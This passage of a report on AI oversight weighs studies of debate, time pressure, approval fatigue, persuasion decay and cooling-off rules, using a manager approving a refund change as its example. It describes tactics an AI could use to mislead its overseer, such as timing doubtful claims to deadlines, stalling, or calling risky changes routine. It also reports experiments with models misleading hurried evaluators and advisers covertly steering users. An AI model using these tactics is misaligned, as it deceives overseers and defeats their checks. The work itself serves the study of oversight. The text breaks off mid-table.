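One side is guaranteed to be right in nearly all these experiments, but not in real decisions. Suppose the manager has one copy of an AI argue that the refund change is safe and another argue that it isn't. If the model misses the fault in the currency conversion, neither copy will mention it. They might argue vigorously about server load instead, and the manager could think that the change had survived serious scrutiny. A different model might miss different things, and a person who knows the payment system might already know about the fault.

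An AI assigned to object will object even when a release is safe, so the overseer learns nothing from the fact that it objected. She has to judge the argument itself, and she may not be able to if it depends on code she can't read. Michael and colleagues worry about debates that become too complicated for the judge to follow. They hope such debates will leave the judge unsure rather than confidently wrong, but their judges were overconfident when they felt most certain.

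Debate may also do little if the debaters have no real advantage over the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with weaker AI models in place of human judges. As Carro and colleagues summarise the results, debate didn't consistently beat simply answering the question when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A manager who asks a cheap model to criticise a stronger one's code could easily get a critic that is no better than the manager at spotting errors.

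Sometimes the debater with the better case argues it badly. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. Both groups expect better debaters to make fewer of these mistakes. But better debaters should also be better at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues used only models whose training tends to make them honest, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

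Some of the judges' mistakes would be easy to prevent. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both cases. The manager could adopt the same rule, so that when an argument changes her mind about the release, the other side can respond before she acts.

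She doesn't need to be present while the AIs argue. Khan and colleagues' judges did just as well reading finished debates as taking part in them. So she could have one AI defend the refund change overnight and another attack it, both quoting from a test log that neither can edit. In the morning she could read the quoted lines first, then the arguments, and then ask about anything both sides left out.

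## What does a time limit do to the overseer's judgement?

Overseers tend to judge somewhat worse and rely on the AI more when they have less time to check its work. A limit on how much the AI may say can have the opposite effect, because it leaves less to check. The two limits are easy to confuse, since "a twenty-minute session" could mean either.

### Three limits that look alike

Suppose the company gives the manager twenty minutes with the AI to discuss the refund change. This could be:

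- a cap on the AI, which has twenty minutes to make its case, while she can study the test logs for as long as she likes
- a cap on checking, which gives her twenty minutes to go through the report and the logs
- a deadline, which makes her approve or reject the release when the twenty minutes are up

Limiting how much the AI may say can protect the overseer, but a deadline or a limit on her checking time can leave her easier to mislead. Suppose the AI makes twelve claims, one of them false, and each takes five minutes to verify. In an hour she can verify them all and find the false one. In twenty minutes she can verify only four, so if she picks them at random, she has a one in three chance of finding the false claim. If the AI may make only four claims, she can verify them all in twenty minutes, although the AI could still leave out something important.

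A deadline works like a cap on checking if it arrives before the overseer has finished. It also rules out checks she can't speed up, such as an overnight test or a question to an engineer who is away until Thursday.

A time limit is a poor way to constrain an AI. The AI in the experiment with elite debaters could write a long reply in under a second. The manager has to read, think and type during a twenty-minute chat, so the time limit constrains her far more than it constrains the AI. A cap on the number of claims would work better.

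### Spotting fraud against the clock

Fraud experiments are a good way to measure how a time limit affects judgement, because the researchers know which messages are fake. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, had 170 people judge 16 messages, half of them scams. Half of the participants had a time limit for each message. They were worse on average at telling scams from genuine messages, with a mean discriminability (d′) of 1.70, compared with 2.49 for those without a limit.

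To translate these numbers into errors, imagine a judge with no general tendency to call messages fake or genuine. Such a judge gets both kinds wrong equally often, at a rate of

Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a rate. The result is about 20% errors with the time limit and 11% without. This is only an illustration, because real participants may have leaned one way or the other.

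The published group averages for d′, 1.70 and 2.49, probably make the participants look better than they were, because they seem to be sums over two types of scam. Across both groups, Lyu and colleagues report an average d′ of 0.88 for scams that threaten a loss and 1.22 for scams that promise a gain. These add up to 2.10, which is also the midpoint between 1.70 and 2.49. Halving the group averages gives error rates of about 34% and 27%.

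The time limit was mild. For each message, the researchers rounded up the average time that the unhurried group had needed, so an average of 36 seconds became a limit of 40. Many people would have finished in time anyway. But participants knew that a missed answer could affect their payment, and they reported feeling much more hurried than the other group. A visible countdown might therefore distract an overseer even when it leaves her enough time.

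The limit made a significant difference only for scams that threatened a loss. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected windfall is such an obvious warning sign that people notice it even in a hurry, while a threatening message takes more careful reading. If an AI tells the manager that customers are losing money by the hour, its message is closer to the threatening kind.

*Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller effect with a much tighter limit. In the study, 224 university students and staff judged 36 emails, half of them phishing. Some had five minutes for all 36, or about eight seconds per email, while the others worked at their own pace and took around 10 to 15 minutes. Time pressure lowered d′ from 1.19 to 1.00 and accounted for only about 3% of the variation between people.

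| | d′ with limit | d′ without | Errors with limit | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, as published | 1.70 | 2.49 | 20% | 11% |
| Lyu and colleagues, halved | 0.85 | 1.25 | 34% | 27% |
| Jones and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.19 | 31% | 28% |

The error rates all assume an unbiased judge. Time pressure added about seven errors per hundred judgements in the fraud experiment, on the more cautious reading of its results, and three in the email experiment.

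A time limit could harm an overseer's judgement more than that of someone reading email. A reader can notice a strange sender address within seconds, so extra minutes help little. A fault in how the refund change converts currencies might take an hour to find, and a manager with twenty minutes would miss it however alert she was.

### Leaning on the AI when time is short

Neither fraud experiment gave people an adviser, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again after a two-week break, this time with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

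The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. For example, an expert who first estimated 40%, saw the AI's estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one.

In about 7% of cases, pathologists abandoned a correct assessment because of a wrong estimate from the AI. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

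The AI also made the experts more accurate overall and made up for some of the harm done by hurrying. It is sensible to rely on a good adviser when time is short, and the experiment gives no reason to stop overseers from relying on an AI that is honest and usually right.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found the same mixture of benefit and risk. Its 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The system improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds.

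Participants didn't reliably accept more of the system's mistakes when they had less time. But the system made only two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. Whatever the time limit, participants were less accurate after the system gave them a wrong answer.

In both experiments, the AI's errors were unintentional and came at arbitrary times. An AI trying to mislead its overseer could wait to make a doubtful claim until she was busiest.

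### A few minutes to judge a persuasive answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had to quickly check answers from AI models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people are likely to rate highly. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than today's.

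For one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was correct. For the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after the training:

| Task | Time allowed | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with rewards designed for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
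| Reading, with rewards based on general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. At 240 words a minute, an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage in the time allowed. The people who had established the correct answers had no time limit, so it was possible to find the mistakes.

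The programming results are closer to the manager's situation. Evaluators in a hurry mostly wrote a few simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so people relied more on their tests. If the manager has ten minutes and the refund change passes the three tests she can think of, that is weaker evidence that the change works than it seems.

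Wen and colleagues gave everyone a time limit, so they can't show how much the limit itself contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same answers and randomly assign them three minutes, ten minutes or an hour.

Later work has cast doubt on the training part of the experiment. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward model, which stood in for a human judge during training, was never given the passage. After fixing both problems in one of the reading set-ups and switching to a newer model, the three researchers found that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was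 learning to mislead.

Their critique also appears as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, with a reply in which Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either.

This defence makes the experiment more relevant to time limits but less relevant to ordinary training. If judges never look at the evidence, training rewards a model much more for sounding right than for being right. The corrected version suggests that the outcome can be very different when judges see the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, so those particular models still appear to have fooled hurried evaluators.

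*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other models. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a large increase. But the model also made more unverified claims and did more paltering (misleading people with true statements). The researchers counted misleading language but didn't test whether more time would have helped readers detect it.

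### Approving requests all day

An overseer can run short of time even without an official limit. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, leaving only a few seconds for each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

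According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show that users are careless. In a more informative test, the agent appeared to ask 1,053 paid testers, partway through a coding session, for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

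The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own code. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. Still, any bias in the 13.6% figure would have to be very large for the true rate to be reassuring.

Users are much more critical of plans and reject 39% of them. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they evidently read the plans. The manager would probably do better to review the whole plan for the refund release once than to approve fifty steps one at a time.

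OpenAI describes the same problem with its own agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. The article doesn't give an approval rate for users; its figure of about 99% is for an AI reviewer that takes the user's place.

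*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more encouraging finding by Anthropic, that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of these users may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

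The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but the people who used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was already at work. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Fatigue can't easily explain this result, because the people with rules answered fewer requests. They may have assumed that a request that had passed through their own rules was more likely to be acceptable. This explanation is only a guess, because Yan compared whole systems that differed in several ways. A firm rule made in advance, such as never releasing a change without a test in foreign currencies, would at least spare the manager from deciding in a hurry whether to skip that test.

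### Deadlines as a sales technique

Salespeople deliberately create deadlines with exploding offers, which expire unless the customer accepts them on the spot. Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests shoppers tend to reject offers made under time pressure* describes a doorstep seller who won't be coming back, a special price that lasts only as long as the phone call, and a used car that another buyer is supposedly about to return for. All three tactics discourage customers from comparing the offer with others.

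These tactics can work even on someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an offer is worth £60 to a customer after subtracting the price. A second shop's offer could be worth anything from £0 to £100, with every value equally likely, and going there costs her £2.

If the first offer stays open, she should look at the second. There is a 40% chance that it is better, by £20 on average, so a visit that costs £2 has an expected gain of £8. If the first offer expires when she leaves, she would be giving up a certain £60 for an average of £48 after the cost of the visit. She therefore buys immediately, and the seller avoids the comparison.

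In *Search Deterrence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2016) analyse a fuller economic model of this kind. They find that, under mild conditions, a single seller profits from discouraging customers from searching, although sellers can end up worse off when they all do it. Customers get products that suit them less well and often pay more. A seller can also charge customers more when they look around and then return, because returning shows that they found nothing better.

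Hurry may explain less of a time limit's effect than one might expect. Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) tested time-limited offers in experiments with university students in *Take it or leave it*. According to a summary by the University of East Anglia, people were 13 per cent more likely to choose such an offer when they had 12 seconds to consider it rather than four. Sugden concludes that the tactic works mainly by preventing comparison, rather than by making people less rational.

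One of the researchers explains in The New Daily (2019) that a seller has to set a time limit short enough to stop customers from looking elsewhere, but long enough for them to convince themselves that buying is right. An AI that demanded an answer within seconds would probably make the manager suspicious, but a deadline at the end of the day could seem reasonable and still leave her no time for the overnight test.

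An overseer can open the test log or ask a colleague, just as a shopper can visit another shop. A customer who walks away from an exploding offer may lose a real bargain, but the manager can still approve the refund change tomorrow. Many countries give people a cooling-off period after a doorstep sale, and the manager can give herself one before she approves anything. If the AI says the release has to happen tonight, she should ask whoever is responsible for the schedule whether this is true.

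### Who gains from a deadline?

A 1998 meta-analysis by Alice Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure made negotiators more likely to concede and to reach agreement, especially when the deadline was close. The live negotiators in Vienna had less time and conceded less, but the pace of the exchange may explain that.

When waiting costs one side more than the other, the patient side has the advantage. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1982 with a model in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. The money loses some of its value to each of them with every round of delay. If A makes the first offer, A's share is

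(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B)

where δ_A and δ_B are the fractions of the value that A and B keep after one round. If a round costs A 1% and B 10%, A gets about 92% of the money. Even if B makes the first offer, B gets only about 9%.

Delay hurts the manager more than the AI, even though they aren't dividing money. Developers want an answer and her other work is piling up, while the AI can go through the same objection ten times and lose nothing. She may eventually approve the release just to end the conversation.

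By contrast, a final deadline is not always a weakness, even when only one side faces it, because it ends the negotiation for both. In experiments published in 2004, Don Moore found that negotiators with a final deadline expected to do worse if they told the other side about it. They did better when they disclosed it, because the other side then made concessions sooner.

The effect of a time limit depends largely on what happens when it expires. If no decision means no release, an AI that wants the release has to convince the manager before the deadline, and she can let the deadline pass if the evidence is too thin. If the release goes ahead unless she objects, delay favours the AI, which could keep her busy with long answers until it is too late to object.

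Telling the AI about the deadline is riskier than telling a human negotiator, because the AI could hold back its weakest claims until the overseer no longer has time to check them. She can prevent this by setting an earlier deadline for the AI's arguments. If she has to decide by five o'clock, she could give the AI until noon to argue for the release and ignore any new argument for it after that. She should still accept warnings until five.

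When a change repairs a fault that is already costing customers money, refusing it by default can prolong their losses. The manager could instead approve the release for only a few days, provided the engineers can undo it. The old version would then return automatically unless she had finished her checks and approved the change again.

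## Does influence fade with waiting, and does it build up over repeated sessions?

Most of the influence of a conversation with an AI disappears within months, but the experiments that found this can't show how much disappears overnight. Waiting seems to help an overseer mainly if she learns something new in the meantime, or if nothing goes ahead until she decides a second time. It is less clear whether influence builds up over repeated sessions. In one experiment, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot hardly moved people's political views, but the participants weren't relying on the chatbot in their work.

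### What remains after months

In September 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* asked its participants to rate the same British policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had taken part received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

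At the follow-up, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. This is a little surprising, because the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and nearly a third of the people in the three opinion experiments didn't take part in it. However, people who had talked to the AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

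After shorter intervals, more of the effect remains. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that a chatbot reduced polarisation in Americans' views on the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effect persisted for a month.

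An AI may also be better at creating lasting doubt than lasting conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but the AI couldn't make them more confident even when instructed to. If the same is true of technical judgements, a manager who suspects a fault in the refund change could still doubt herself weeks after the AI talks her out of it.

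### Why a night is different from a month

A result for one month is compatible with very different losses overnight. Suppose that 39% of an effect remains after 30 days, the middle of the range in the 2025 experiments. If people lose the same fraction every day, the share that remains after t days is

0.39^(t/30)

which comes to 97% after one day. But people usually forget fastest at first. A curve that flattens out, such as

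(1 + t)^(−0.274)

also reaches 39% after 30 days, but leaves only 83% after the first.

| | After 1 day | After 1 month | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction lost every day | 97% | 39% | Practically 0% |
| Fast loss at first, then slower | 83% | 39% | 21% |
| Experiments | Unknown | 36% to 42% | 14%, after 5 to 10 months |

The second curve fits the long follow-up better, although the two sets of experiments used different models and topics. Even on that curve, if a chat raised the manager's confidence by 10 points, more than 8 of those points would remain the next morning. Many other curves fit equally well, so the real overnight loss could be larger or smaller.

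Forgetting removes true information as well as false. Suppose the AI truthfully told the manager that refunds in pounds had passed every test, and falsely told her that refunds in other currencies had passed too. As she forgets both claims, she becomes less inclined to approve the release, but no better at telling good advice from bad. She may also remember a claim but forget where it came from. Psychologists have documented a "sleeper effect", in which people discount a message at first because they distrust its source, then find it more persuasive as they forget the source.

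In a written exchange, the manager may not forget much, because she will probably reread the AI's report in the morning. The follow-up surveys measured people's opinions after months of ordinary life, not after they had read the same arguments again.

New information can undo an AI's influence much more reliably than waiting. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Someone can only correct a claim if they know it is false, so waiting overnight helps the manager most if someone runs the foreign-currency test before morning.

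### Cooling-off rules in the United States and Europe

Lawmakers have used deliberate delay against persuasive sellers for about sixty years. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the idea to a 1964 British law on hire purchase, which Michigan and other American states soon copied. The early American laws mostly dealt with door-to-door sales. Supporters pointed out that customers can't walk away from a seller in their home as they can in a shop, and that some people buy only to get the seller to leave. They also hoped that sellers would give up high-pressure tactics if buyers had a few days to reconsider.

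The American rule today applies to door-to-door sales worth more than $25, according to a summary by the Federal Trade Commission. The full text is in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Buyers can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. The seller has to give them two copies of a cancellation form, tell them aloud that they can cancel, and return any payment within ten business days of receiving a cancellation. A contract can't waive the right to cancel. The seller also can't pass the buyer's debt on to a finance company until midnight on the fifth business day, which helps keep the sale easy to undo while the buyer is deciding.

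The European Union gives buyers longer. Its Consumer Rights Directive, in the chapter *Consumer information and right of withdrawal for distance and off-premises contracts*, gives them 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from a contract made at a distance, such as online, or away from the seller's premises. For services the period starts on the day of the contract, but for goods it starts when they arrive, so buyers can inspect them before deciding. A similar rule for the refund change would start the period when the manager receives the test logs, rather than when the AI recommends the release.

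Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to offer a way to withdraw electronically. Customers first choose "withdraw from contract here" and then confirm, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that withdrawing should be as easy as making the contract. Many approval systems don't meet this standard. The manager can approve a release with one click, but to reverse it she may have to find an engineer and explain what has changed.

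### Why so few buyers cancel

American businesses that must offer a cooling-off period told Sovern in a survey that few customers cancelled. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person about the right to cancel. Sovern infers that spoken notice makes the right more effective. But sellers who mention it may differ from the others in what they sell or how they treat customers, and the survey relied on the sellers' own accounts.

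Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) found somewhat more use of the right in Australia. Based on 1,500 telephone interviews, it estimated that about 8% of consumers in the state had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. The share of contracts cancelled could be much lower, since each person may have signed several in that time. Consumers who cancelled often did so just after signing or just before the period ran out.

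Buyers may rarely cancel because they don't know they can, or because they have grown attached to the purchase. In Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, a researcher who studied in-home sales of educational software recalls that customers were very unlikely to cancel within ten days of signing, even though the software was poor and expensive. The article attributes this to psychological defences, including apathy, that stop people from changing their minds about something they already consider theirs.

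The right to cancel might even increase the seller's influence. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) considers how cooling-off periods interact with reciprocation and consistency, two tendencies that salespeople exploit. For example, a buyer who hears "you can always change your mind" may see the offer as generous, feel more comfortable signing, and then want to stand by the decision. Similarly, if an AI tells the manager that engineers can reverse the release at any time, she may approve the release with less thought and never look at it again.

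A more encouraging explanation, which Sovern gave Marketplace (2024), is that businesses may be responding to cooling-off periods by offering better deals, which customers don't want to cancel. If so, the right to cancel is working even though hardly anyone uses it. An AI might likewise make fewer false claims if it has learned that overseers check its claims the next day and that false ones have consequences.

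The right to cancel during a cooling-off period also makes little difference when people have already had time to think. Consumer Affairs Victoria reports that buyers rarely cancel contracts for building work or retirement villages, because those with doubts usually drop out during the long negotiations before signing. A manager who has exchanged messages with the AI for two weeks would probably gain less from a cooling-off period than one who approves a release at the end of a twenty-minute chat.

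### Withdrawing a decision or confirming it

Under a cooling-off rule, a sale stands unless the buyer cancels it. An overseer could reverse this default, so that an approval given on Monday takes effect only if she confirms it on Tuesday. Consumer Affairs Victoria describes a related kind of cooling-off period that puts a buffer between a decision and its effect, which some places use for firearms and large gambling payouts. A buffer affects even people who never reconsider, but only by making them wait.

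Suppose the manager wrongly approves ten releases in a year, and re-examining a faulty release reveals the fault half the time. If she can withdraw approvals but re-examines only a fifth of them, she stops one of the ten. If she has to re-examine every approval before confirming it, she stops five, but every good release waits a day, and longer if she is ill or forgets.

This advantage depends on her looking again. A second click could easily become automatic, like the approvals people give AI agents all day. It would help if she had to enter something on the confirmation form that she didn't know on Monday, such as a new test result or a colleague's answer to a question. If she has nothing to enter, she hasn't learned anything from the delay.

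Consumer Affairs Victoria similarly says that cooling-off periods are most useful when new information is likely to emerge before they end, and have few benefits when problems appear only long afterwards. If the refund change causes an error that shows up only in the monthly accounts, waiting one night won't reveal it, but a trial on a small number of accounts might.

### When waiting makes people give in

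Bargaining experiments suggest that a delay can make people more willing to accept a bad deal. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many people reject a small share as unfair, even though they would be better off accepting it. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that people accepted less than 20% of low offers when they had to answer immediately, but 60% to 80% when they answered about ten minutes later.

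A longer delay had a less consistent effect. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz tested a 24-hour cooling-off period in a large internet experiment. The delay made people less likely to reject unfair offers when they were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash.

In this game, giving in is arguably the sensible choice, because rejecting an offer costs both sides money. An overseer's refusal, by contrast, may prevent a harmful release. If she is annoyed because the AI has dodged the same question three times, her annoyance is a reaction to real evidence, but by the next morning she may feel that she overreacted. If she wants to sleep on a decision, she should first write down what bothered her, so that she still considers the objection after the annoyance has passed.

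Banks use delay more selectively. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need the time to investigate. The hold doesn't depend on the customer having doubts, which matters because a successful fraudster removes them. The bank can also use the time to contact the customer and ask who requested the money.

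The benefit of these holds is hard to measure because a customer who abandons a payment during a hold may have escaped a fraud or may only have lost patience with a genuine purchase. To find out, researchers would have to hold some suspicious payments at random and let others through, which would expose some customers to losses the bank could have prevented.

A company could copy the selective part of this approach, for example by releasing most software changes immediately but holding any that affects payments, can't be undone, or is described by the AI as urgent. An AI that knew these criteria could try to avoid a hold, for instance by describing a risky change as routine, so someone other than the AI would have to classify the change.

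### Eight weeks of covert argument

An overseer may consult the same AI hundreds of times, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

In principle, the effect could become large. If every session moves someone by s points, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next session, the total approaches

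s / (1 − r)

If influence fades at a constant daily rate and 39% remains after a month, about 80% would remain after a week. Weekly sessions that each shifted opinion by 10 points would then add up to a shift of nearly 50 points. This is almost certainly too high, because people who have heard an argument once are unlikely to move as far the second time. Still, fading doesn't rule out a build-up if the sessions are frequent enough.

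*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated covert persuasion outside a survey. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that this was its purpose. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

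Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 21-point shift isn't directly comparable to shifts on a 0 to 100 scale in other experiments, because a small change in attitude can flip the answer of someone nearly undecided.

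The covert effect could be zero or somewhat larger than measured. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error would be up to 0.09 standard deviations. Even at the top of that margin, the covert effect would be only about a third as large as the open conversation's.

Timing may have exaggerated the gap. The open conversation came last, so its effect was probably fresh when it was measured, while people had weeks to forget some of the covert arguments. If the effect of the open conversation faded as in the earlier follow-ups, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month and 0.05 after five to ten months. The covert effect would presumably fade further too, but the long-term difference could be much smaller than the measured gap between 1 point and 21.

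The covert chatbot could also argue its case only when its topic came up. People probably don't often mention economic policy while asking for help with an email or a recipe, so the experiment can't show whether hidden arguments were weak or just rare. This distinction hardly matters for judging the effect on voters, because the experiment reflects how they use chatbots. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly contrasts the large effects in studies with the lack of evidence for AI persuasion in everyday life.

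The manager has less protection of this kind, because she raises the topic herself every time she asks whether a change is safe.

Covert influence can be strong when people have asked for advice. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people one of three AI advisers for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. One adviser was neutral. The other two were secretly instructed to promote an inferior option, and one of them also used established influence tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these two advisers raised preference for the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

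Like the chatbot in the eight-week experiment, these advisers hid their aims, so secrecy alone probably doesn't explain why eight weeks of argument had so little effect. The more important difference may be that Sabour and colleagues' participants wanted help with a choice they hadn't settled, and some of the options were unfamiliar. The manager's position is more like theirs than like that of someone with a long-held opinion about economic policy. However, their consultation was brief and they had little at stake.

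### Trust in an adviser that is usually right

The eight-week experiment measured whether the effects of many small arguments add up. Months of good advice might also make an overseer easier to persuade with a single false claim later. An AI wouldn't need to say anything misleading before then, so an experiment that measures only the gradual drift of opinions would miss this risk.

How helpful people find an AI is a poor guide to whether they should trust it. When Sabour and colleagues studied financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, not far below the 97.5% for the neutral one. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards than people it had argued out of one. If this happens to overseers, a misleading session could leave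 them more willing to believe the AI in the next one.

A good record also tends to make people less watchful. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did several tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. Similarly, Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often later in a session. Both results concern minutes or hours. Over months, people might become even less careful, or they might learn where the AI tends to go wrong and check those places more.

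Part of this trust is justified. If the AI has given the manager 200 accurate reports in a row, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1.5%, using the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. But this holds only if the next report is like the previous 200. Suppose an AI is honest about routine changes and lies only about a rare kind that matters to it. Until such a change comes up, its record is identical to an honest AI's, so the manager can't use the record to tell which kind of AI she has. A long run of accurate reports on button colours and spelling mistakes is therefore weak evidence about a change to refunds.

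A direct test would randomly assign people to work with an accurate adviser for a day, a month or six months. The adviser would then give some people in each group the same false recommendation and others a true but surprising one. Without the true recommendation, researchers couldn't tell whether long experience had made people more gullible or just more willing to accept advice, which would be useful whenever the advice was right.

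Until someone runs such an experiment, a company could measure its own overseers' vigilance by planting errors. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and telling screeners afterwards whether they noticed. A senior engineer could insert a false claim into one in twenty of the AI's reports and reveal it before the manager's decision takes effect. This would give the manager practice and measure how many planted errors she misses. But the engineer could only plant errors he or she could think of, so a good score wouldn't show that the manager could catch a deception designed by a more capable AI.

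## Can an intermediary or a panel protect the person who decides?

An intermediary can protect an overseer by telling her something specific about the AI's advice before she makes up her mind. In an October 2026 experiment, an interface that exposed an AI's manipulative tactics removed most of the AI's influence on people's beliefs, but the interface relied on information that a real reviewer wouldn't have. AI systems given only the conversation still miss a lot of manipulation. A panel of people can also help, as long as its members write down their own judgements before hearing anyone else's.

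### Four jobs for a reviewer

Suppose the senior engineer or a second AI reads the report on the refund change before the manager does. The reviewer could do any of four things with the report, and each could introduce a new kind of error.

| The reviewer | What this can remove | What error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Flags suspect passages | Pressure that works because the manager doesn't notice it | False alarms, and too much trust in passages without a flag |
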